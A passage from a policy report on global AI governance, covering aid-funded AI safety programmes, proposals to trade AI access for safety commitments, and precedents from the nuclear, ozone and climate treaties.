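The five projects had a year to run from February 2026, so it is too early to judge their results. The founders chose the projects but will need funding to complete them, and it is unclear how much they have because Aneja's launch speech named partners but no budget. India's national AI programme promised support, and the Global Center on AI Governance's own research partners include Meta, Google, the Gates Foundation and GIZ.

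Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras worried about how many new networks were starting, including others in Africa, in China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate. Another, the UN-supported AI Capacity Development Network, began in Geneva in July, with a Kenyan university, JKUAT (2026), among its founders. All of them are likely to invite the same few specialists.

### Aid programmes with safety components

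AI for Development (AI4D) is a five-year partnership between the UK's Foreign Office and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries. It is behind the 13 laboratories that Malhotra mentioned in Geneva. Some of its grants are small. IDRC's *AI and digital governance* describes a 12-month project with CAD 134,000 to cover India, the Middle East, South America and sub-Saharan Africa. An even split would give each CAD 33,500, which might pay for part of a researcher's time but not for a testing laboratory.

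The AI4D Funders Collaborative includes the British, Canadian, German, Japanese and Swedish aid agencies, the Gates Foundation and the charity Community Jameel. Its website lists a commitment of more than $100 million, apparently from around the end of 2024. Britain alone had set aside a similar sum for its AI safety taskforce.

The $100 million cannot be divided neatly into safety and development. The funders define responsible AI as "ethical, inclusive, safe and sustainable", so Hausa recordings could count towards any of these aims. The funders coordinate work on local languages, computing power, gender and inclusion, evaluation, and agriculture. Evaluation is the closest of these to safety testing, but the recordings might prevent more medical mistakes than a separate safety project. The funders could make the division clearer by reporting what they spend on testing before launch, monitoring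 afterwards and handling complaints.

Other European schemes combine the two aims to different degrees. GIZ's programme supported the thirteen assessments of AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. GIZ and the EU are helping Eswatini write a national data policy, according to EEAS's *EU proud to support Eswatini in developing national data policy* (2026). The policy could reduce privacy harms before the government buys any AI.

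France and Italy have put more emphasis on innovation. *Kenya and France Push Africa Forward AI Clusters Across Six Countries* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a French-Kenyan programme covering six countries has €1.9 million for African language models, or about €317,000 per country if shared equally. *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (UNDP, 2026) reports that a forum organised by Kenya and Italy offered computing power to 130 innovators working on climate resilience, food security and voice AI in local languages. The organisers of such schemes could reduce harm at little extra cost by asking recipients to test their tools with local users before expanding.

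Aid cuts threaten this work, though their effect on AI programmes is hard to separate from the general decline that Ward describes. The UK, which jointly funds AI4D with Canada, plans to reduce its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. A proportionate cut to a £10 million programme would remove £4 million. Ministers might protect AI because it is fashionable, but monitoring would still be easy to cut, since few people notice the accidents it prevents.

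### How a grant could lead to a safer product

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is an AI4D laboratory that works directly on safety. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched it in September 2025 with funding from IDRC and the UK, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* lists the hub's aims as research, capacity-building and influence on policy. These aims do not include approving products, so a ministry and a regulator would have to act on the hub's research before it could protect anyone.

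Suppose the hub tested a service like the one in Sibande's example, which advises pregnant women in Malawi by text message. The figures below are invented, but the steps are the ones a real programme would need:

1. *Funding:* IDRC and the UK pay researchers in Cape Town, who hire midwives in Malawi.
2. *Design:* The midwives write 200 messages in the words their patients use. Forty describe emergencies.
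3. *Testing:* The service answers all 160 routine messages correctly but recognises only 30 of the emergencies. It is right 95% of the time and still misses a quarter of the women in danger.
4. *Purchase:* The health ministry refuses to pay until the seller fixes the fault and passes a second test with new messages.
5. *Use:* A nurse reads every message that the service marks as urgent and a sample of the others. The ministry repeats the test whenever the seller changes the model.
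6. *Complaints:* A woman who received bad advice can call a number and speak her own language. The person who answers can send her to a clinic, record the case and suspend the service.

The last two steps must continue for as long as women use the service, which is difficult for a donor whose grant ends after one year or five. The ministry would therefore need its own budget for the nurse, the repeat tests and the telephone line. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in New Delhi that companies, too, must keep evaluating their products after release.

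It would also need a regulator that could act against the seller. Kenya is considering an Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, which would create an independent commissioner and stricter duties for high-risk systems, according to EY (2026). The Cabinet also set up a committee on AI in June whose mandate includes safeguards, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A commissioner with enough staff and the legal power to take individual complaints could investigate one patient's text messages, which a committee of ministers is unlikely to do.

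### Donors' priorities, lost staff and endless workshops

Critics of aid often suspect that donors decide what recipients study, and the core funders of the AI4D Funders Collaborative do choose shared themes, even though one of their principles is to support leadership from the Global South. But the Cape Town hub's priorities differ in part from those of the AI Security Institute in London. Jonathan Shock, who leads the university's AI initiative, considers existential risks important but thinks safety work has neglected other problems in Africa, according to IT-Online.

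Shock's independence is only modest evidence against the objection, because the funders also say they want African priorities to come first. A harder test would be whether a centre that works with Meta or Google could publish damaging findings about one of their models. Money from a developing country's own government can create the same difficulty. The Global South Network, for example, might hesitate to investigate how Indian officials use AI while it depends on their support. Several funders would help, as long as no single one could close a project by leaving.

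Programmes may also train people who then leave. AI companies want to hire people who can find faults in AI models, and would probably pay them much more than a government does. One remedy is to create good jobs nearby. The French-Kenyan programme aims to help young African researchers turn their work into businesses, which gives them a reason to stay, though a start-up may still take them away from the regulator, as a company in London would.

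Trainees who leave the region can still be useful. A Kenyan tester who joins a foreign laboratory could improve its Kiswahili tests and might return later with more experience, but the regulator would be short of a tester in the meantime. Funders should therefore pay for permanent posts as well as courses. They should also report how many trainees still work in the region after three years, because course attendance is a very poor measure of whether the region has kept their skills.

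People in developing countries, as well as outside critics, complain that programmes stop at workshops. Kenyan health specialists speak of "pilotitis", a cycle of small projects that never become lasting services. In 2026, 155 people from government, universities and companies started a group to break that cycle, according to HELINA's *Kenya Launches National Community of Practice to Drive Responsible AI in Healthcare* (2026). The group is itself a forum for discussion, so it will succeed only if hospitals end up with better tools.

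Meetings sometimes produce things people can use, such as the public prompts from the joint language test. The Kenyan study of AI support for clinicians shows that researchers can test AI on a large scale in ordinary clinics. A funder could encourage more of this by holding back part of each grant until a tool has passed a local test and its users have somewhere to complain. The funder would have to set those conditions carefully, because a project team that needs quick results may choose an English-speaking hospital in the capital over a rural clinic where the tool is more likely to fail.

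## Can access to AI be exchanged for safety commitments?

Richer states can probably trade access to AI for safety commitments from some developing countries, if they offer something those countries can't easily get elsewhere. Open-weight models have made this harder, because anyone can download a good one without promising anything in return. The trade also makes most sense with a fairly small group of countries, such as those with large data centres or AI companies of their own. Most developing countries have little frontier AI activity to restrain, so they have little to offer in return.

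In *issue linkage*, negotiators settle two matters as one package, exchanging a concession on one for a concession on the other. *Conditional access* is one such package, in which only states that accept stated safety obligations receive AI resources.

### What would richer states share?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines *benefit sharing* as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. It describes three motives: faster growth in developing countries, more control by those countries over their own technology, and geopolitical advantage. Geopolitical aims include winning allies and customers as well as getting other states to adopt safety standards.

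Only donors with a geopolitical motive need something in return. A donor who wants better clinics in Malawi does not need to ask Malawi to pass a safety law. The motives can also conflict. If the United States subsidised cloud computing for Ghana on condition that Ghana used only American providers, it might gain an ally and help Ghana's economy grow, but Ghana would have less control over its technology.

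The danger depends on what the richer state shares. Computing power is both valuable and risky because the same chips can run a crop adviser or train a new model. A supplier can't recall physical chips, but Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify customers' workloads to spot attempts to train high-risk models. They also discuss controls built into the chips, which still need a lot of research.

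Sharing a model carries less risk if its developer hosts it and can limit how much users modify it. A developer that releases the weights loses that control. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Sharing money poses the least AI risk, and the recipient government can spend it on electricity or nurses if it needs those more. But corruption can divert the money, and cash alone gives a country no influence over AI. Sharing services is also fairly safe. The United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in orbit, because debris threatens everyone's satellites. Warnings about software flaws would be a good equivalent for AI, since a bank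 that fixes its systems doesn't threaten the country that sent the warning.

### Three proposals

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) sets out the most complete proposal for exchanging access to AI for safety commitments. Member states would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits, and keeping non-members from developing or obtaining high-risk systems. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted the terms.

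Under O'Keefe's proposal, the countries that gain most from frontier AI would have to pay for the benefits offered to developing members. Those members could choose among subsidised use of models, help with adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash, and they would help write the agreement from the beginning. Their obligations would be narrow, because the agreement would leave any model without dangerous capabilities to national law.

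Each member would write the common standards into its own law. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, and members would review one another, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Powerful members would also use their intelligence services to monitor compliance. A state that broke the rules could lose its supply of frontier chips and software. O'Keefe admits that nobody yet knows whether such monitoring can work at an acceptable cost, and that governments may be lenient with their national champions.

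The Oxford framework, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what countries need in place before they can use what they receive.

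A workshop linked to the framework produced more concrete plans, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published before the New Delhi summit. In one, India would use its public supercomputers to provide computing credits to partner countries, host multilingual models and train officials, so a developing country would be the one giving access. Another would use patent pools, in which owners license their inventions together, as some drug companies have done for life-saving medicines. The shared models and data would come with standards on safety and consent, partly through licences. A licence is a reasonable check on a company that can be sued and has a reputation to protect, but it would do little to stop a criminal who had already downloaded the weights.

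Stauffacher starts from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on extra rules for banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system and left the rest of banking to national regulators. Stauffacher would divide AI in a similar way, into three layers:

- *Binding rules* for loss of control over frontier systems and for their misuse in biological, cyber or military attacks.
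- *Voluntary technical cooperation* on matters such as testing methods and incident reports.
- *National choice* on everything else, including data policy and how people may use AI.

The binding rules would cover only models trained with about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations that also show capabilities well beyond earlier systems. That amount of computation is 10 to 100 times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. In return for accepting the rules, developing countries would get shared regional computing centres, open models that development banks pay to build and maintain, and help with adapting open models. Stauffacher wants governments to negotiate the duties and the access together in the Global Dialogue, although the Dialogue cannot make rules.

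| Proposal | Who provides access | What recipients accept | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | The states that gain most from frontier AI | Safety laws for frontier AI and limits on supplying non-members | Inspectors and other members, with expulsion as the penalty |
| Oxford framework and workshop | Public computing programmes such as India's, and owners of patents | Safety and consent standards, and limits on spreading dangerous capabilities | Licensors, where a licence applies |
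| Stauffacher | Richer states and development banks | Binding rules on extreme risks | The Scientific Panel reviews the threshold, but none of the layers includes an inspectorate |

Stauffacher's design requires the least of developing countries and would probably be the easiest to sign, but it is also the weakest on enforcement. Scientists with good data can review a threshold, but detecting a company that has secretly crossed it requires inspectors with the right to enter its facilities.

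*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a compromise between hosting a model abroad and giving it away. An American-led partnership of governments and companies could transfer a frontier model to a licensed company in each participating state, which would then sell access to local users. International inspectors would check that the company had not copied the model or retrained it for dangerous purposes. Each country would have a working system within its borders that a foreign company could not switch off with one command. But each licensed company would also give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

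### When would a state join?

A government deciding whether to join has to compare the offer with what it could get without signing anything. Suppose it joins when:

*A − O + s > c*

*A* is the value of the access a state gets inside the agreement, and *O* is the value of the access it could get outside. The cost of meeting the obligations, *c*, includes regulators' salaries and business the state turns away. The last term, *s*, is the gain in safety that depends on the state's own decision to join. It is usually small, because a state benefits from other states' restraint whether it joins or not.

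The figures below are invented and could stand for millions of dollars a year.

| Situation | A | O | s | c | A − O + s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor alternatives | 10 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 8 | Joins |
| Good alternatives | 10 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Stays out |
| Good alternatives, larger offer | 12 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 6 | Joins |
| Good alternatives, lighter duties | 10 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Joins |

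The offer is the same in the first two rows, and only the alternatives differ. With these figures, the state stops joining once *O* reaches 6. The sponsors can then offer more, ask for less, or try to make the alternatives worse, as O'Keefe's limits on non-members would.

Governments will not calculate this precisely, and they also join agreements to please an ally or avoid embarrassment. The example still shows that an access programme could be worth a great deal to a country and yet give it no reason to accept inspections, if a rival supplier offered nearly as much without them.

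### How much are open-weight models worth as an alternative?

Open-weight models have increased *O*, particularly for countries that can run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on sale. That was how long it had been since a closed model on public sale, Claude Fable 5.1, first reached Kimi's score of 337 on an index of general ability. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

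Other measures give somewhat longer delays. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months on its own index. For cyber tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. None of these comparisons include the models that laboratories keep private.

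An education ministry that takes a year to buy software would hardly notice a three-month delay in getting access to a frontier model. Early access therefore adds little to *A* for that ministry, and a promise of it would give the ministry little reason to accept a new inspection regime. Getting access three months earlier would matter much more to a central bank under attack by criminals with newer tools.

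A downloaded model is of limited use to a country without the computers to run it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that even Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. *O* is therefore higher for India, which has public supercomputers and many engineers, than for Malawi. Sponsors who want to persuade developing countries should also therefore offer what cannot be downloaded: computing time, reliable electricity and trained staff.

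Price also matters. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription would cost at least a fifth of average annual income in a low-income country. A large discount on closed models could be worth more to a school there than early access to the newest model, though people elsewhere might get the discount by disguising their location.

O'Keefe wrote in July 2024, when American companies had a larger lead, but already expected competition from Chinese technology offered with fewer conditions. If a country were expelled from "Chips for Peace" now, losing access to software would be a weaker threat than losing access to chips. Bringing China into the agreement would strengthen the threat, because Beijing could require its companies to stop publishing their best models. Developing countries would then lose their best free alternative, and might reasonably see the agreement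 as a deal between two suppliers to raise the price.

### The nuclear precedent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the usual model for trading access for restraint. It has been in force since 1970 and nearly every country belongs to it, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The nuclear powers also promised in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament.

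Developing countries did receive some nuclear assistance. The Vienna Group of Ten, a group of NPT members, reports that 146 states, 35 of them among the least developed countries, have taken part in the IAEA's technical cooperation projects, which include cancer treatment and crop breeding as well as power stations. But that figure would include a country that received only a single training course. Article IV of the NPT does not set an amount of help or a deadline, and the IAEA relies mainly on voluntary contributions to fund the projects. Stauffacher writes that many people in the Global South think the bargain has under-delivered.

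Access to nuclear technology has not always depended on accepting limits on its use. In 1974 India, which had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming a group to tighten their controls, which also made supplies harder to get for some states that had signed. In 2008 the group exempted India from its restrictions, although India still had not joined the treaty. Countries that had accepted the treaty's limits for decades could reasonably question what they had gained by doing so.

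The treaty's 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed text, the third failure in a row. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) explains that the disputes were mostly about other parts of the bargain, including Iran's nuclear programme. The failure is therefore weak evidence about Article IV, but it does show how resentment builds when one side thinks the other has stopped doing its part. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it "simply wrong" for nuclear powers to expect restraint from others without keeping their own disarmament promises (IPS (2026)). Yet the treaty has survived more than fifty years of such complaints, and North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal.

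AI would be harder to police than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. The same AI model can help both a nurse and a hacker, and a thief can copy it without removing the original. AI chips, unlike models, are physical objects, but O'Keefe points out that they have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. An AI agreement that restricted chips as tightly as that uranium would do far more economic damage.

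### The ozone fund

The best precedent for trading AI access for safety commitments is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries got about ten extra years to meet the main deadlines. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the agreed extra costs of switching to safer chemicals. If a refrigerator factory in India needed new equipment, the Fund could pay for it.

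China and India had refused to join without financial help. The Fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million set aside in case both joined, which they did. The Fund has since approved more than $4 billion for projects, and the world has phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals the original agreement controlled. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the Fund's executive committee, so the donors cannot run it alone.

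In the terms of the joining example, the Fund reduced *c*. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the agreement, which reduced *O*. Much of this could apply to AI. A similar fund could pay a country's extra costs of complying with a safety agreement, such as testers' salaries, secure storage for model weights, or an office that receives incident reports. Donors could calculate those costs more easily than a fair share of AI's benefits.

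The comparison with the ozone agreement fails on substitutes and detection. Chemical companies could make replacements for most of the banned products, so factories could keep selling refrigerators. Nobody has a replacement for frontier AI that does the same work without the danger. Cheating on the ozone agreement also left traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of a banned chemical, and they later traced a large part of them to eastern China. Emissions then fell. A hidden AI training run uses a lot of electricity, but it leaves no chemical trace that a distant laboratory can measure.

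### Differentiated duties in climate law

The UN climate convention of 1992 put heavier duties on developed countries, a principle that the Global Digital Justice Forum wants to apply to AI. Its signatories also acknowledged that how far developing countries carried out their commitments would depend on how well developed countries kept their promises of money and technology. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) names the convention as a model for AI, along with the technology-transfer provisions of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property.

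Richer countries have a poor record on money, although they did eventually deliver. In 2009 they promised to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. By the OECD's count, they raised $83 billion in 2020 and passed the target in 2022. Most of the public money came as loans. In 2024 richer countries agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035, while developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion.

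Dennis and colleagues note that many technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism came with restrictive intellectual property terms, which made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology to local conditions. A Kenyan hospital would face the same problem if it could use an AI model but not retrain it in Kiswahili.

Climate law also shows the danger of tying duties to a list of countries. The 1992 lists placed China among the developing countries, and it stayed there while it became the world's largest emitter. A similar list for AI could be out of date within months. Stauffacher's rule would avoid this by basing obligations on what a system can do. A Chinese, American or Indian company would have the same duties once its model crossed the capability threshold, and income would affect only who pays for the help.

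The two problems also have different causes. Almost every country emits greenhouse gases and so has emissions to cut. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so asking 150 governments to reduce their share of it would achieve very little.

### Would the trade spread dangerous capabilities?

Sharing AI to make it safer could have the opposite effect. If more people have capable models, more people might misuse them, and having more developers near the frontier might pressure all of them to skip safety tests. Dennis and colleagues cite research in which narrowing the gap between a leader and a follower encourages the follower to race. Sharing safety research can also help attackers, who can learn what to try from a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) describes this tension between sharing advances in safety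 and limiting the spread of risky capabilities.

The concern about racing applies to perhaps a dozen countries. Subsidised access to a hosted model would not make Malawi, for example, a competitor to OpenAI. Misuse is a concern in more countries, but the risk from hosted access should be compared with the risk from models people can already download. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, published but not yet released to users, into working attacks. A safety agreement that persuaded hospitals and banks to use a monitored model instead of an unguarded one would reduce their exposure to some risks, but criminals would keep using the unguarded one.

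A hosted model is the safest form of access but also the easiest to take away, as the US government showed in June. A sensible package might combine an older open model, which the recipient country would keep, with monitored use of a newer one for tasks such as cyber defence.

### Could powerful states use access to coerce weaker ones?

Access to AI could be exchanged for safety commitments, and some proposals more or less recommend it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised Washington to use chips "to cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states". In their summary of the GovAI report, Clare, Manning and Dennis point out that a leading state with geopolitical aims may see a recipient's dependence as an advantage.

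The joining example shows why a state's agreement doesn't prove that it has benefited. The country with good alternatives (*O* = 7) stays out because membership is worth only 6 to it (10 + 1 − 5). If the sponsors then use export controls to cut *O* to 3, joining becomes the better choice and the country signs, but it now has 6 instead of the 7 it had before the controls. The agreement might still leave it better off if the added safety from other members' restraint were worth more than 1 to it.

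Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect the rivalry between the United States and China to make this worse, as each uses access to gain influence. They also find the record in other fields discouraging. For instance, poorer countries that supplied genetic resources for medical research have usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products. They suggest that states with bargaining power should lead instead, such as India, which is OpenAI's second-largest market and could demand better terms than most countries.

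A better-designed agreement would limit its conditions to safety. It could require a data centre to keep model weights secure, but not require a country to buy only American cloud services or vote with China at the UN. Members could also let an independent panel decide when to suspend a country's access, and give recipients half the votes, as the ozone fund does.

### Who would enforce the promises?

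Developing countries have good reason to doubt promises of aid. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, but only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that target in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. Companies' promises can be just as unreliable. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns so that any profit above the cap would go to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap in 2025, after becoming far more valuable.

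The calculation changes if a country doubts that the promised access will arrive. If it never arrives, the country with poor alternatives, where *A* is 10 and *O* is 3, must still meet its obligations and falls back on outside supplies worth 3. It should join only if it thinks the chance of delivery is above 57%. If the agreement also made it give up its outside suppliers, the chance would have to be above 70%, so exclusive contracts make a doubtful promise harder to accept.

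Recipients can break their promises too. O'Keefe worries that a state might collect chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Sponsors could reduce the risk by sending help in stages, with each delivery following a completed inspection, though whichever side moves first at each stage still has to trust the other. Richer states could also pay several years' money in advance into a fund they don't control, which would give developing countries more reason to trust the offer than a pledge of future payments would.

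Courts and sanctions cannot enforce an exchange of AI access for safety commitments against a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation, because they depend on the offender having something to lose. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question what recourse other countries would have if a party with sole control of AI development broke an agreement. Developing countries would be safer with benefits they already hold, such as trained engineers, local data centres and downloaded models, than with a share of profits that a dominant power promises to pay later.

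### Why pay countries that pose little frontier risk?

Most governments couldn't build a frontier model. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing to train GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $78 million, and a forecast that a single training run could cost up to $1 billion by 2027. If Malawi promised never to train a model above Stauffacher's threshold, it would give up nothing, and nobody else would be noticeably safer.

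This weakens the case for trading AI access for safety commitments with every developing country, but some have something to offer. Gulf states have large data centres, Southeast Asia has been a route for smuggled chips, and India has its own AI companies. Their cooperation could substantially affect whether an agreement between the leading powers holds. They also tend to have better alternatives than Malawi, so these states, whose commitments are the most valuable, will probably demand the most in return.

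Smaller countries can help control misuse by investigating criminals who use AI from their territory, reporting incidents and sharing what they learn. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares this with biosafety, where an accident in a poor country can threaten rich ones. This work costs little by the standards of frontier AI, and richer states could pay for it without a broader deal on access to AI.

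Most other help should not be exchanged for safety commitments. Dennis and colleagues recommend that willing donors start straight away with low-risk support, such as internet connections and AI applications for health or education. Requiring safety commitments for this aid would improve safety very little. It would also favour countries that have chips or companies to bargain with, and leave Malawi with one of the weakest claims to help.

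## Should safety or development be raised first?

The best order depends on the case. In an AI emergency, governments should deal with safety first and bargain later. In a long aid relationship, a donor can start with the recipient's own problems and build safety into the work. When a treaty would require much of developing countries, negotiators should settle both subjects together, and richer states should then fulfil their commitments first, because losing what they put in would hurt them less.

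### Three meanings of "first"

People who disagree about whether safety or development should come first often mean different things by "first". They may mean the subject that opens the conversation, the one negotiators settle first, or the one governments have to act on first.

In the Montreal Protocol, safety came first in some of these ways but not in others. Talks opened with the danger to the ozone layer, and countries agreed on limits before they created the fund. But developing countries had extra time to comply, so help could reach them before most of their duties began. A diplomat could cite the protocol as a success for putting either safety or development first.

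The order of topics in a speech is weaker evidence of what a government would settle or do first, but officials notice it. The morning after António Guterres listed his priorities at the Global Dialogue, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, reminded delegates that safety was at the top of the list, according to the United Nations transcript.

Officials rarely say outright which subject should come first, so some of the attributions below are inferences from what they emphasised:

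| Position | Main reason | A supporter | Basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first | Some harms cannot be undone | António Guterres, UN secretary-general | He ranked safety first |
| Development first | Duties require trust and capacity | Kashim Shettima, Nigeria's vice president | Inferred |
| Present harms first | People already suffer them | Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister | Inferred |
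| One package | Neither works without the other | Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados | She called the two inseparable |
| Frontier states first | Few countries can create the worst dangers | A 2025 proposal for an agreement led by the United States and China | It sets out stages |

### The case for safety first

Guterres gave his clearest ranking of safety and development on 23 November 2026, after a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Asked what people should take away, he said first that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety" and then that AI must reduce inequality, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

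The main argument for raising safety first is that some harms are irreversible. A government that delays a useful tool can introduce it next year, but nobody can recall published model weights or an engineered virus that has begun to spread. Iluobe and Selvan make a similar argument about institutions. Countries choose suppliers, infrastructure and standards early, and these choices become hard to reverse. A ministry that puts off safety until it has a thriving AI sector may find that it has already signed hospital contracts that determine who can inspect the software.

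Early safety agreements can also be hard to reverse. If ten rich states wrote a treaty within a year, its definitions might suit their laboratories and courts, and later members would struggle to change them. The lock-in argument therefore supports joining early talks on both safety and development more than it supports putting either one first.

Delaying development can also do permanent harm, because patients can die of conditions that an AI tool would have diagnosed in time. The argument for putting safety first because some harms are irreversible is strong for a model that could help start a pandemic, but much weaker for an AI maths tutor.

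A practical objection is that many countries could not carry out the safety duties they would be asked to accept. A duty to report AI incidents, for example, would have little effect in a country where nobody receives the reports. Gill said before the Bridgetown summit that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). The World Bank counts 25 low-income countries, so at least 19 must have no team.

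In a video message to Bridgetown, Emmanuel Macron argued that governments should make safety a condition of trade by requiring agreement to the principles of the Paris Call before granting access to markets. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, up from six countries and ten companies two weeks earlier. This condition could influence companies that want French customers. But a start-up in Nairobi might have to prove to a foreign buyer that its product is safe before it has earned enough to pay for the tests.

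### The case for development first

Shettima delivered Nigerian President Bola Tinubu's statement at the UN General Assembly in September, saying, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, describe this as resistance to a "risk-first approach". Shettima also acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, and he did not ask for safety talks to wait.

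The South Centre also only implies its view. Its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) calls for governments to carry out existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress, which suggests that old promises of help should come before new duties. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, takes a different position and has promised not to regulate AI preemptively. A government that dislikes regulation in principle may still dislike it after its economy has grown.

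The best argument for development first is that a country needs trust and capacity before it can take on obligations. A government without trained testers can't keep a promise to test AI models. It may also doubt that help will follow, given how late the promised climate money arrived. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said in New Delhi that "trust is built through inclusion", according to Digital Watch. But he was not arguing for development first, and he added that developers should occasionally pause to test and audit their systems.

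*AI治理，全球南方国家需要的是什么* (申, 2026), by two academics at China Agricultural University, argues that governments should consider safety and ethics as part of development more broadly. Its main example is farming. A system trained on data from large farms may give poor advice to smallholders, and officials would discover this only by studying how those farmers work. The paper does not argue for postponing safety, since it also wants developing countries to join international rule-making sooner and governments to learn to assess risk.

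Putting development first has two weaknesses. A donor who has already delivered computers has less influence over how people use them. Also, no one can say exactly when a country has "enough" capacity, so a minister who dislikes inspections could delay them for decades. Negotiators could reduce this second problem by tying each duty to a particular capability. For example, a country might have to start reporting serious incidents six months after its response team opened, and start publishing test results once it had a laboratory.

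Governments can also start talking before they trust each other. *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* (Komaitis, 2026) gives the example of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who first met in Geneva in 1985, when relations were dangerous. They resolved few disputes there, but two years later they signed a treaty to eliminate a class of missiles. The comparison is less encouraging for weak states. Each leader could destroy the other's country, which gave both a reason to keep talking. Malawi has no comparable leverage over the United States, so early help may be the best evidence of good faith it can get.

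### Starting with harms people already suffer

A compromise would address fraud, dangers to children and faulty health tools first, and frontier risk later. In New Delhi, Gobind named online fraud, scams and deepfakes as immediate risks. This may mean he would start with them, but he also wanted institutions able to anticipate the next generation of risks. Osama Manzar of India's Digital Empowerment Foundation came closer to stating a priority when he compared AI safety to road safety, where the main aim is to protect people from cars.

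Governments find near-term harms easier to act on. Iluobe and Selvan point out that these harms have identifiable victims, fit existing laws and create political pressure at home. For example, a member of parliament whose constituents have lost their savings to a voice-cloning scam can see the problem without knowing about misalignment. Near-term harms can also bring richer and poorer countries together. Brookings reports that advanced economies made commitments on child safety in the summer of 2026, including joint measures against AI-generated sexual abuse images, and that France involved India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions.

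Some of the work would also help against frontier risks. By February 2026, 25 organisations in nine countries had filed reports under the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Cormann considered incident reporting the most important safety infrastructure to build next. A bank in Lusaka could use the same form to report a chatbot that deceives customers and an AI agent that breaks into its network. Handling many ordinary reports would better prepare officials for a very serious one.

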